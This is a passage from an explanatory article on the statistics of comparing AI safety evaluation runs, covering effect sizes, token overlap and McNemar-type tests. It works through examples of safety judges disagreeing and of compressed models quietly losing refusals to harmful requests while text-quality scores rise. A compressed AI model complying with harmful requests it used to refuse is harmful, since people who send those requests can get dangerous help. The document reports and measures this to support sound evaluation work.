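| Difference in points | 2.7 | 11.0 | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Number needed to harm | 36 | 9 | 111 | 17 |

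Cohen's h is Cohen's own effect size for two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₂ − 2 arcsin √*p*₁

The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where proportions vary less from sample to sample. This makes a given h about equally easy to detect at any starting rate, so h is useful for choosing a sample size. Encarnación and colleagues used it this way when they compared ChatGPT's website and API, calculating that they needed at least 197 questions to detect an h of 0.2.

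As a description of harm, though, h has much the same fault as d. An h of 0.2 can mean a rise in the unsafe rate from 5.6% to 11.0%, or from 1% to 4.0%. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a model to interview psychiatric patients and compared it with the untrained version. The share of consultations with a favourable rating for the list of possible diagnoses rose from 33.3% to 68.3%, an h of 0.72. In separate tests with deliberately difficult simulated patients, the share in which the model recommended a treatment that was unsafe for the patient fell from 6.2% to 0.8%, an h of about 0.3. The second h is less than half the first, even though the rate of a dangerous error fell nearly eightfold.

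The odds ratio divides the odds of an unsafe verdict in one run by the odds in the other, where the odds are the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of safe ones. For judges A and B it is (2,915/32,090)/(1,955/33,050) = 1.54. If the analyst counts safe verdicts instead of unsafe ones, the odds ratio becomes 1/1.54, which describes the same gap. Logistic regression also produces odds ratios, so they suit an analysis that has to allow for repeated prompts or several changes at once. Encarnación and colleagues report odds ratios for yes-or-no outcomes such as accuracy, and use Cohen's d only for continuous ones such as the similarity of two texts.

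The drawback of the odds ratio is that people read it as a ratio of rates. The two are nearly equal when unsafe verdicts are rare but differ widely when they are common. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, the unsafe rate was 97% with one scorer and roughly 45% with another. The first rate is about 2.2 times the second, but the odds ratio is about 40.

The risk ratio is one unsafe rate divided by the other. Most readers can understand it without help, and it shows a tenfold rise as tenfold. But it depends on which verdict the analyst counts. On the same 960 responses, unsafe verdicts rise by 49% from judge A to judge B, while safe verdicts fall by 3%. The ratio also doesn't show how many responses were unsafe, is undefined when the first rate is zero, and is unstable when the counts are small. Schmidgall and colleagues' psychiatrists found invented clinical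 details in 5 of 60 consultations with the untrained model and 1 of 60 with the trained one. The ratio is five, but the difference is only four consultations, and a test of the paired results gave a p-value of 0.22.

An operator can multiply the difference in percentage points by the number of harmful requests to get the number of additional unsafe responses. If a service receives a million harmful requests, a rise from 0.1% to 1% means 9,000 more unsafe responses. But the difference doesn't show the relative change, since it is 0.9 points whether the rate rises from 0.1% to 1% or from 40% to 40.9%.

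Number needed to harm restates that difference as a count. In medicine, it is the number of patients treated for each additional patient harmed, and it equals one divided by the difference in rates. For judges A and B it is 35,005/960, or about 36, so switching to judge B adds one unsafe verdict for every 36 responses. This is a net figure, since judge B added 1,498 unsafe verdicts and removed 538. The name fits a comparison of two models better than one of two judges, because changing a label doesn't harm anyone. The number becomes very large when the two rates are nearly equal and is undefined when they are the same.

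The same result can get different verbal labels from d and the odds ratio, so an author could often get a preferred label by choosing which statistic to report. *Effect Sizes*, a reference sheet from the Center for Evidence-Based Management (CEBMa), gives thresholds for small, medium and large effects for both d and the odds ratio, with 1.5, 2.5 and 4 for the odds ratio. By these thresholds, the rare-harm example is small by d and large by the odds ratio. The change from one Gemini judge to the other falls between small and medium by d, and between medium and large by the odds ratio.

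For most safety comparisons, the best summary is the two unsafe rates with their counts, followed by the difference in percentage points and the risk ratio, which show the absolute and relative change. All the measures in the table use only the two totals, so they can't detect flips that cancel out. In the ten-item example, the original and reshuffled runs differ on four verdicts, but d and h are 0 and both ratios are 1.

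### The paired version, d_z

When both runs cover the same items, an analyst can subtract one score from the other for each item and divide the mean of these differences by their standard deviation. The result is d_z:

d_z = mean paired difference/standard deviation of the paired differences

For verdicts, each difference is 1 (newly unsafe), −1 (newly safe) or 0 (unchanged). The mean difference is the net change, and the formula becomes

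d_z = net change/√(flip rate − net change²)

For judges A and B this is 0.0274/√(0.0582 − 0.0008) = 0.11, almost the same as d. The match is a coincidence of these data. The two statistics are related by

d_z = d/√(2(1 − ρ))

where ρ measures how strongly the two runs' scores go together across items (it is the ordinary correlation when the two standard deviations are equal). At ρ = 0.5 they coincide, and ρ for the two judges happens to be 0.56. If the judges' unsafe rates stayed as they are but the overlap between their unsafe verdicts changed, d would remain at 0.11 while d_z could be anywhere from 0.07, with no overlap, to 0.17, with the greatest possible overlap.

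So d_z rises as the runs become more alike. Suppose a small edit to judge A's instructions turned 350 of its safe verdicts unsafe and changed nothing else. The unsafe rate would rise by one point, d would be 0.04, and d_z would be 0.10. d_z is larger because the change was consistent. This makes it useful for planning a paired test, which can detect consistent changes with fewer items. But anyone who reads it as an ordinary d will overestimate the size of the change.

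Schmidgall and colleagues' main comparison shows how much d_z can differ from an ordinary d for graded scores. Psychiatrists played the same 60 patients for the trained and the untrained model, and a separate panel scored the transcripts from 1 to 5. The trained model averaged 3.04 and the untrained one 2.32. The mean paired difference, calculated from unrounded averages, was 0.73, and d_z was 0.77. Converting that to an ordinary d, perhaps to compare it with a study of two separate groups, requires ρ, the correlation between the two models' scores on the same patient. The ordinary d would be 1.09 if ρ were 0, and 0.49 if ρ were 0.8. By Cohen's labels, the first is large and the second small.

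In the same study, a language model also scored the transcripts. On a composite of all the ratings, d_z was 0.71 for the psychiatrists' scores and 1.48 for the model's. As Schmidgall and colleagues point out, d_z divides each rater's average gain by how much that rater's score differences vary from patient to patient. A rater whose differences vary less gets a higher d_z for the same average gain, so the larger d_z doesn't show that the model's scores improved twice as much. The psychiatrists and the model agreed about which transcript was better for 41 of the 60 patients, slightly less often than chance predicts, for a kappa of −0.14.

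A report that gives "Cohen's d" for paired runs should therefore state which standard deviation it used. Ideally, it should also give the two means, both standard deviations and the correlation, so that readers can calculate either version of d.

### Variance explained

Some papers report the percentage of variance that a factor explains, usually written as *r*² or η². For two runs of equal size it follows directly from d:

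*r*² = d²/(d² + 4)

Since d is small for rare outcomes, the share of variance explained, which depends on the square of d, is tiny. The choice between judges A and B explains 0.29% of the variance in their verdicts. The tenfold rise from 0.1% to 1% explains 0.37%, and the change from 47% to 53% explains almost the same share. Most of the variance in a set of verdicts arises because some responses are unsafe and others are not, so a change can add many unsafe responses and still explain very little of it.

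East Carolina University's *Cohen's Conventions for Small, Medium, and Large Effects* describes a well-known example from medicine, a trial reported in 1988 that compared aspirin with a placebo. The correlation between taking aspirin and having a heart attack was 0.034 in size, so aspirin explained 0.12% of the variance. But aspirin cut the rate of heart attacks by 45%, from 189 of 11,034 doctors on the placebo to 104 of 11,037 on aspirin. Safety evaluations can produce the same contrast. Gringras found that the type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, although one scaffold lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

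An effect's verbal label can change when d is converted to a correlation. A d of 0.8, the threshold for a large effect, corresponds to a correlation of 0.37. That is a medium effect on CEBMa's sheet, which sets the threshold for a large correlation at 0.5.

### Graded harm scores

Cohen's d works much better when the judge gives a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, tested judges that gave scores from 1 to 5 and judges that chose only between acceptable and unacceptable. The judges that gave scores did better when checked against labels from parents and specialists. According to the paper, a binary verdict is easier to interpret but discards information about whether one response is riskier than another.

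With such scores, the standard deviation is a separate quantity that measures how much responses vary in severity. Suppose only scores of 4 or 5 count as unsafe, and a change to the model moves many responses from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. The unsafe rate would stay the same, but d would reflect the increase in severity. Developers may want to know about this increase before the next change moves some of those responses into the unsafe range.

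Standardising also helps when there is no common unit. If one judge scores harm from 1 to 5 and another from 0 to 100, a gap of half a point on the first scale can't be compared with a gap of six on the second without some conversion. Xu and colleagues use d to compare the share of distinct words, a quantity with no familiar unit, in texts written by three models. For each pair of models, d was below 0.2 for English texts and between 0.66 and 1.49 for texts in languages for which the models had little training data. Here d shows the contrast better than the raw shares would.

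Averages of graded scores can still hide the most harmful responses. Suppose every response in one run scores 2, while in another run 80% score 2, 15% score 1 and 5% score 5, the most harmful grade. Both means are 2, so d is zero. An evaluator who reports d for graded scores should also report the share of responses at the top of the scale.

Cohen's d needs an interval too, because a small d from a small sample is compatible with a sizeable difference in either direction. With 100 independent responses in each of two runs, an observed d of 0.11 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.39. For paired runs, or several responses to each prompt, the analyst can resample whole prompts as described for percentage agreement and recompute d each time. Schmidgall and colleagues resampled their 60 pairs of consultations 10,000 times and obtained an interval from 0.47 to 1.02 around the psychiatrists'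 d_z of 0.71.

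## Does token overlap between responses say anything about their safety?

Token overlap is computed from the responses, unlike percentage agreement and Cohen's d, which are computed from the verdicts. An evaluator can therefore measure it without a judge and with very little computation. It shows whether a change to the precision or the serving software altered the model's output, but it is weak evidence about whether the output became more or less safe. In an extreme case from Larsen's data, both judges read the same stored text, so the overlap is 1 for every response, but they still disagree about 2,036 of them.

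### Two pairs worked by hand

Token overlap, the share of distinct tokens that two responses have in common, is the Jaccard index of their token sets *A* and *B*:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, also counts two empty responses as identical.

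Suppose a model refuses the same harmful request in two runs. In the first it writes "I can't help with that request" and in the second "This is something I won't assist with". Both responses are safe, but they share only two of their 11 distinct words, "I" and "with", so their Jaccard index is 2/11, or 0.18.

Suppose a user asks about two medicines that are dangerous in combination. One run answers "It is not safe to take both medicines at the same time", and the other gives the same sentence without "not". The first response has 12 distinct words and the second has 11 of them, so the index is 11/12, or 0.92. The first response is safe, but the second could kill someone. An evaluator who treated any overlap above 0.5 as "same behaviour" would get both pairs wrong.

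### What else moves the number

The index depends on what counts as a token, so overlap figures from different tools are not comparable. Encarnación and colleagues used whole words in lower case, while the contrastive decoding study used the model's own tokenizer, which often splits words into pieces. Many tokenizers split "can't" and "won't" so that both contain the piece "'t", and count the full stop as a token. With such a tokenizer, the two refusals share four of 13 tokens and the index rises from 0.18 to 0.31. Some tokenizers also represent a word differently at the start of a text than after a space, in which case the two "I"s no longer match and the index falls to 3/14, or 0.21.

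Some analysts first remove common words, because "the" and "with" appear in almost any English text. This makes overlap more misleading in both examples. One refusal keeps only "help" and "request" and the other keeps only "something" and "assist", so their overlap falls to 0. Lists of common words often include "not", and removing it raises the overlap of the two medical answers to 1.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) measured how often this kind of matching misses paraphrases in safety analyses of the same system by different language models. Its program removes common words and counts two entries, such as two descriptions of a hazard, as the same if their overlap exceeds 0.4. The paper checked this against sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Token overlap found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches, depending on the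 type of entry. The paper treats the embedding figure as an upper bound, so some of the extra matches may be wrong. Embeddings wouldn't reliably fix the medical example either, because a sentence and its negation often have similar embeddings.

A large difference in length between two responses keeps the index low. If one response has 10 distinct tokens and the other has 100, the index can't exceed 0.1, even if the long response contains every word of the short one. A model that used to refuse in one sentence and now adds a paragraph about where to find help would score close to zero. *When Stability Fails* (2026), which compares sets of genes that language models selected, also reports the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared elements by the size of the smaller set. This coefficient would be 1 for the longer refusal, but also for a response that repeats the old refusal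 and then gives the harmful instructions.

A small change also lowers token overlap less when the responses are long. If two answers share 300 distinct tokens and one has 15 more that specify a lethal dose, the overlap is 300/315, or about 0.95.

Finally, a set has no order and no repeats. "Turn off the power before you open the panel" and "Open the panel before you turn off the power" have an overlap of exactly 1, although only the first is safe advice. A response that repeats one sentence a hundred times also has an overlap of 1 with a response that consists of that sentence alone.

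### The same questions through two interfaces

The study of ChatGPT by Encarnación and colleagues recorded both the wording of the responses and the answers ChatGPT chose, so the two can be compared directly. The sample had 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench. The researchers put each question to GPT-5.3 Instant three times through the API and three times through the website with web search on, and did the same with it off, collecting 4,812 responses within a week.

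For each question, the researchers compared the three API responses with one another, the three website responses with one another, and every API response with every website response. The differences between repeats on the same interface are the baseline, so a difference between the interfaces matters only if it is larger than those.

| Questions | Different answer: API twice | Different answer: website twice | Different answer: API and website | Overlap: API twice | Overlap: website twice | Overlap: API and website |
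|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 8.9% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| BBQ, search | 12.8% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| SafetyBench, no search | 4.3% | 8.2% | 10.3% | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SafetyBench, search | 8.7% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

In every row of the table, responses from different interfaces have the lowest overlap and the most disagreement about the answer. Disagreement tended to be higher where overlap was lower, with a correlation of about −0.69 across the table's 12 pairs of values.

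The interfaces differed much more in wording than in answers, though. Token overlap was 0.32 lower between the interfaces than between two API runs, which the study reports as a Cohen's d of −1.67, far beyond Cohen's threshold for a large effect. The odds of a disagreement in answers were 1.51 times as high between interfaces as within one. A common conversion multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, which gives a d of about 0.23, a small effect. The comparison is rough because the two baselines are not quite the same. On BBQ without search, the interfaces shared only 15% of their words but chose the same answer 87% of the time.

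Turning on web search increased both the token overlap between interfaces and their disagreement. On BBQ, overlap rose from 0.15 to 0.26 and disagreement from 13.0% to 16.3%. On SafetyBench, overlap rose from 0.16 to 0.25 and disagreement from 10.3% to 11.3%. The increases in disagreement are small enough to be due to chance, but the much larger increases in overlap clearly didn't improve agreement.

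Response length probably explains some of this. Without search, 39.1% of the API's SafetyBench responses contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of the website's. Two bare answers that pick the same option have an overlap of 1, which helps explain the 0.77 for repeated API runs. A bare answer and a paragraph have an overlap close to zero even when they pick the same option. With search, only 4.9% of the API's responses were bare answers, and the overlap between its repeats fell to 0.38.

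The researchers also used sentence embeddings to measure how similar the explanations were, leaving out the chosen option. On BBQ without search, the average similarity was 0.76 for two API responses, 0.83 for two website responses and 0.57 for one of each (1 is the maximum). The website was therefore more consistent than the API by this measure, but less consistent by token overlap. It seems to have given much the same explanation in more varied words. The website's chosen answers also varied slightly more often than the API's, so in this case the embeddings were more misleading than token overlap.

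All of these answers were choices between fixed options. The model refused only six times, so the study can't show how overlap relates to refusals.

### Text quality and refusals under quantization

Developers often check a compressed model by scoring its text on ordinary tasks such as summarising and answering questions. If the scores don't drop, they may assume that its refusals haven't got worse either. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that assumption on 45 compressed versions of six models with up to 7 billion parameters, comparing each with the least compressed version of the same model.

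The quality measures included BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare a text with a reference answer, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Kadadekar called a version a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while its quality rose, or fell by no more than 2. Nine versions met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it on quality. The AWQ and GPTQ methods store each of a model's weights in 4 bits, and the Q3_K_S and Q2_K formats use roughly 3 and 2 bits.

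| Model and compression | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
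| Mistral 7B, Q2_K (near miss) | −2.1 | −11.4 |

In five of the ten versions, BERTScore rose while refusals fell, and the three largest gains in quality came with the three largest drops in refusals. A developer who looked only at the quality scores would have approved the first version in the table, even though its refusal rate had fallen by 68 points.

Better text doesn't consistently predict fewer refusals. Under AWQ and GPTQ, Qwen2.5 1.5B produced worse text and also refused less often. Across the compression levels of each model, BERTScore and the refusal rate moved together in three models and in opposite directions in the other three. For all 36 combinations of a quality measure and a safety measure, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others, so no single rule for inferring safety from quality would work for all six models.

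The quality scores and the refusal rates came from different prompts. The study is therefore evidence against inferring refusals from responses to harmless tasks, but it doesn't test whether overlap between responses to harmful prompts would have revealed the losses.

Another part of the study suggests such a comparison might have helped. Models that lost many refusals also tended to lose their stock openings, and their refusals became longer and more varied. Kadadekar combined four such features into a score that flagged all ten versions in the table for direct safety testing and placed 23 of the 45 in a low-risk group. The increase in distinct openings alone identified nine of the ten. Kadadekar chose the weights using these same models, so the score would need recalibrating for others.

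### Overlap between flagged items

The Jaccard index has a second use in safety evaluations, which is easy to confuse with token overlap. The elements can be items instead of tokens. One set then contains the items that the first run labelled unsafe, the other contains those that the second run labelled unsafe, and in the notation of the paired table

J = *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*)

For judges A and B this is 1,417/(1,417 + 538 + 1,498), or 0.41. Of the 3,453 responses that at least one judge labelled unsafe, both judges labelled 41% unsafe. Percentage agreement is 94.2% for the same verdicts because it also counts the 31,552 responses that both judges labelled safe.

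This figure is positive agreement on another scale. If positive agreement is *P*, then J = *P*/(2 − *P*), so a positive agreement of 0.58 corresponds to a J of 0.41. The two always rank comparisons in the same order, so a paper needs to report only one.

Like positive agreement, the index isn't zero for unrelated verdicts. Its value by chance follows from the two unsafe rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

1. If the verdicts are independent, both judges label a response unsafe with probability *p*₁*p*₂. For judges A and B, this is the figure of about 163 responses from the calculation of kappa.
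2. At least one judge labels it unsafe with probability *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂. Here that is 0.1345, or about 4,707 responses.
3. The expected index is the first probability divided by the second:

expected J = *p*₁*p*₂/(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) = 163/4,707 = 0.03

The average of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the averages, so the third step needs a proof. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) give one in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods*, for ecologists studying whether two species tend to live in the same places. Applied to verdicts, the proof considers only the responses that at least one judge labelled unsafe. Each has a 0.03 probability of being labelled unsafe by both judges, so the expected share is 0.03 however many such responses there are. Chung and colleagues suggest subtracting 0.03 from the observed index, which leaves 0.38 for judges A and B.

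The unsafe rates also limit the index to at most 0.67. Judge A labelled 1,955 responses unsafe and judge B labelled 2,915, so even if B had flagged every response that A flagged, the index would be 1,955/2,915. The observed 0.41 is roughly midway between the value expected by chance and this maximum.

Chance overlap rises quickly with the unsafe rate. When both sets contain the same share *k* of the items, the formula reduces to *k*/(2 − *k*). *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026), a study of image classifiers, reports values of 0.053 when each set holds 10% of the items and 0.333 when each holds half. At 90%, which is plausible for a strong jailbreak against a weak model, the value is 0.82.

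Subtracting chance can change which of two overlaps looks stronger. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions in two ways, once for the correct option and once for the incorrect ones. They compared the sets of questions that a model got right each way. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the overlap was 0.75 on general reasoning questions and 0.78 on medical questions. But the model was right more often on the medical questions, so chance alone would give an overlap of 0.61 on those and 0.49 on the reasoning questions. The reasoning overlap is therefore further above chance, even though it is lower.

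Safety researchers can apply the index to any set of items, including those on which a judge's verdict changes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* reports overlaps well below 0.2 between the sets of items on which different judges' verdicts change.

### Finding changed responses and choosing which to read

An exact text comparison is a better test of whether a model's output changed at all than the Jaccard index, which can be 1 for different texts. If the judge is consistent, reviewers can skip identical responses and concentrate on the rest.

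A reviewer who reads only the responses whose text changed may still have many to read. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) gave a small model 3,380 mathematics, knowledge and programming questions, then restarted the same software with the same settings and asked them again. The text changed for 24.6% of the questions, but whether the answer was correct changed for only 1.4%. Storing the model's working memory of the conversation at lower precision changed the text for 54.2% and correctness for 3.4%. At these rates, a reviewer would have to read 16 to 18 changed texts, on average, to find one changed result. The ratio could be different for refusals.

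The reviewer also cannot safely skip texts that barely changed. In one of Rane's mathematics problems, the new response matched the old one for the first 46% of its characters, then added one word while restating a sentence. The rest of the working differed, and the final answer changed from 26 to 13.

The share of changed texts is more useful for comparing whole models. In Kadadekar's study of batching, it strongly predicted which of 15 models had the most refusal flips (r = 0.909). A developer with limited time could use it to decide which models to test first.

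For single items, token overlap is most useful alongside the verdicts. If the verdict flipped but the overlap is close to 1, either a few decisive words changed or the judge labelled nearly identical texts differently. If the verdict flipped and the overlap is low, the model may have given a different answer, or it may have reworded a refusal that the judge then failed to recognise. When Kadadekar reviewed 63 apparent flips by hand, only 17 were real changes in behaviour, and reworded refusals caused some of the false ones. Some responses with low overlap and an unchanged verdict are also worth reading, because a judge that misses new harmful advice will label both versions safe.

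## Which chi-squared test fits two runs on the same prompts?

When two runs cover the same prompts, McNemar's test is usually the chi-squared test that fits. It uses only the flips, the prompts whose verdicts differ between the runs. Percentage agreement, Cohen's d and token overlap describe the runs' results, while a chi-squared test assesses whether chance alone could plausibly explain them. Several tests are called chi-squared because they all compare their result with the same chi-squared distribution, but their values can differ more than fiftyfold on one set of verdicts.

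### Three tests on the same verdicts

The table applies three of these tests to judges A and B in Larsen's data.

| Test | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's test of association | the paired table with the one that unrelated verdicts would produce | 11,163 |
| Pearson's test of two rates | 1,955 unsafe of 35,005 with 2,915 of 35,005, as if the judges had read different responses | 203 |
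| McNemar's test | the 1,498 flips to unsafe with the 538 flips to safe | 453 |

With independent responses, each value would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time if the hypothesis being tested were true, and analysts usually call a result beyond that threshold significant. The responses here share 876 prompts and so are not independent. The values show how the tests differ, but they don't yield valid p-values. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the hypothesis is true.)

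Pearson's statistic squares the gap between the observed and expected count in each cell of a table, divides the square by the expected count and adds up the results. In the test of association, the expected counts assume that the two judges' verdicts are unrelated. Both judges called 1,417 responses unsafe, against about 163 expected from the kappa calculation, and that cell alone contributes 9,662 to the total of 11,163. The test therefore shows that the judges agree more than unrelated judges would, which few people would doubt. It doesn't test whether their unsafe rates are equal. It also can't distinguish agreement from disagreement, because squaring removes the sign. If judge B's verdicts were all reversed, the two judges would agree on only 5.8% of responses, but the statistic would still be 11,163.

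Pearson's test of two rates addresses a more useful question, whether both judges have the same underlying unsafe rate. But it assumes that each judge labelled a separate sample. Here both labelled the same responses, and a response that judge A calls unsafe is far more likely than average to be called unsafe by judge B. A sample with many borderline responses would raise both rates together, so the gap between them varies less from sample to sample than the test assumes. The test therefore understates the evidence of a difference, giving a chi-squared value of 203 where McNemar's test gives 453.

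### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the paired test in 1947. Two runs have equal unsafe rates exactly when *b* = *c* in the paired table, so the test asks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain. For judges A and B:

1. There are *b* + *c* = 2,036 flips. If the underlying rates are equal, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss.
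2. The expected number of flips to unsafe is half of 2,036, or 1,018, with a standard deviation of √2,036/2 = 22.6.
3. The observed number is 1,498, which is 480 more than expected, or 21.3 standard deviations.
4. Squaring 21.3 gives 453.

In symbols, (*c* − (*b* + *c*)/2) divided by √(*b* + *c*)/2 simplifies to (*c* − *b*)/√(*b* + *c*), and the statistic is its square:

χ² = (*c* − *b*)²/(*b* + *c*)

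McNemar's test uses only the items whose verdicts differ between runs, so adding 35,000 prompts that both judges call safe would leave the value at 453. The test also detects the broken judge that calls everything safe, giving a value of 1,955 because all 1,955 of its flips go the same way. But it can't detect changes when equal numbers of verdicts flip in each direction, so it gives 0 for the original and reshuffled runs in the ten-item example.

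Dividing the top and bottom by *n* shows that the statistic equals *n* × (net change)²/(flip rate). A given net change is therefore weaker evidence when it comes with more flips. For example, ten flips to unsafe and none to safe give a value of 10, while 55 to unsafe and 45 to safe give a value of 1, although both cases add a net ten unsafe verdicts.

### When there are few flips

The chi-squared distribution only approximates the coin-toss probabilities, and the approximation is poor for small counts. A common rule is to use the exact binomial test when there are fewer than about 25 flips. If there are *m* flips and the larger group has *k* of them, the exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of *k* or more heads in *m* tosses, capped at 1.

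*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judge models with human labels on 50 medical responses and counted how often each judge was more lenient or stricter than the human. The p-values below are calculated from those counts, which are small.

| Judge | More lenient | More strict | Exact p | McNemar's χ² | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 1 | 0.0003 | 13.2 | 0.0003 |
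| Opus | 16 | 3 | 0.004 | 8.9 | 0.003 |
| Gemini | 12 | 3 | 0.035 | 5.4 | 0.020 |
| Grok | 10 | 4 | 0.18 | 2.6 | 0.11 |

The approximation makes the evidence against Gemini and Grok look stronger than it is. Some software subtracts 1 from the difference between the counts before squaring it. This correction brings Gemini's p-value to 0.039, close to the exact one. But the exact test runs almost instantly, so there is little reason to approximate.

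The two-sided exact test needs at least six flips to reach significance at the 5% level, however many prompts a run has. Five flips in one direction give a p-value of 2/32 = 0.063, and six give 2/64 = 0.031. For the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that Abbas and colleagues tested, all four flips were lost refusals, but the p-value is 0.125, so the test can't rule out chance.

### Three verdicts

When the judge can also return "partial", the paired table has nine cells. Larsen reports these counts for the two judges:

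| | B: comply | B: partial | B: refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: comply** | 1,417 | 532 | 6 | 1,955 |
| **A: partial** | 558 | 1,842 | 197 | 2,597 |
| **A: refuse** | 940 | 1,580 | 27,933 | 30,453 |
| **Total** | 2,915 | 3,954 | 28,136 | 35,005 |

The Stuart–Maxwell test extends McNemar's test to such tables by asking whether the two judges use all the labels equally often. For three labels, let *D* be judge A's total for a label minus judge B's, and let *m* be the number of flips between two labels in either direction. The subscripts R, P and C stand for refuse, partial and comply. Then

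χ² = (*m*_PC *D*_R² + *m*_RC *D*_P² + *m*_RP *D*_C²)/(*m*_RP *m*_PC + *m*_RP *m*_RC + *m*_RC *m*_PC)

*D*_R = 2,317, *D*_P = −1,357 and *D*_C = −960, while *m*_RP = 1,777, *m*_RC = 946 and *m*_PC = 1,090. The test statistic is about 1,986. The 5% threshold is 5.99 instead of 3.84 because there are two degrees of freedom, since any two of the differences determine the third.

McNemar's test on each pair of labels shows which labels account for the overall value. The statistic is 1,076 for refuse and partial, 922 for refuse and comply, and only 0.6 for partial and comply, where 558 flips one way almost balance 532 the other. So nearly all of judge B's 960 extra unsafe verdicts come from responses that judge A labeled as refusals. An evaluator who wanted to reconcile the judges should examine those responses before the boundary between partial and full compliance.

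### Detecting small losses in compressed models

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, used McNemar's test to check whether compressing a model made it less accurate. Their benchmarks measure general ability, but the method works equally well for safety verdicts if "unsafe" replaces "wrong".

They use an exact one-sided test, which counts only losses as evidence. Its p-value is the probability of at least the observed number of right-to-wrong flips if each flip were equally likely to go either way. When losses outnumber gains, this is half the two-sided value, so the test can detect smaller losses. A safety evaluator can use it to look for a rise in the unsafe rate if they choose the direction before seeing the results. Picking whichever direction looks worse afterward doubles the false alarm rate.

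Kübler and colleagues also calculate how much precision pairing adds. If two runs of *N* items both have accuracy γ, the variance of the difference in an unpaired analysis is 2γ(1 − γ)/*N*. For paired runs with equal underlying accuracy, the true variance is the flip rate divided by *N*, because only items that flip contribute to it. With an accuracy near 50% and a flip rate near 10%, which are typical for compressed models, the two variances are 0.5/*N* and 0.1/*N*. Ignoring the pairs therefore makes the variance five times too large and the standard error about 2.2 times too large. The gain is smaller for judges A and B, where the unpaired variance is 0.129/*N* and the paired variance is 0.058/*N*.

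The table shows four of their comparisons. The 8B model answered 25,282 questions in each run and the 70B model answered 20,282. The cache is the model's working memory of the conversation.

| Model and change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Change in accuracy (points) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same command run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
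| Llama 3.1 8B, FP8 (8-bit version) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | −0.29 | 0.025 |

The third row shows how much the choice of test can matter. Pearson's test of two rates, which uses only the two accuracy figures, gives 3.2, below the threshold of 3.84. McNemar's test gives 17.3 for the same answers.

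The fourth row is the paper's example of detecting a loss of only 0.3 points. Kübler and colleagues write that their tests can "confidently" attribute such a loss to real degradation. That seems too strong, because a two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.050 and the comparison was one of 17 in the same table. The evidence for the 0.79-point loss is far stronger.

They also object to using the flip rate as a sign of damage, as Dutta and colleagues recommend. Running the same command again changed the correctness of 1.3% of answers. Using different serving software, fewer GPUs or an older type of GPU changed 2.4% to 2.8%, with no significant loss of accuracy. These flips come from rounding errors, which make it hard to say what flip rate an undamaged model should have. The share of flips that are losses has a natural reference point of one half, its value whenever the underlying accuracy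 is unchanged. The FP8 version and the 8-bit cache had almost the same flip rate, but only the cache lowered accuracy.

The objection is sound if the evaluator wants to know whether a model has become worse overall. It matters less to a developer who wants each request to get the same verdict as before. FP8 changed the result on 2,201 questions, but McNemar's test detects no difference because about as many results changed in one direction as in the other.

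Since only flips count, Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the 8B model ten times on a 12,032-question benchmark with some randomness in the sampling, and 5,604 questions never changed. The remaining questions included 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that 4-bit compression caused and 1,662 of the 1,864 that the 8-bit cache caused. A safety evaluator could save money the same way by dropping prompts that a model always refuses. But dropping the unchanged questions would have missed 356 of the flips under 4-bit compression. In a safety test, the missed flips could include the first harmful answer to a prompt that the model had always refused.

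### Repeated responses to the same prompt

McNemar's test assumes that flips are independent, which is often false when an evaluation includes several responses to the same prompt. Whether these repeats are a problem depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to.

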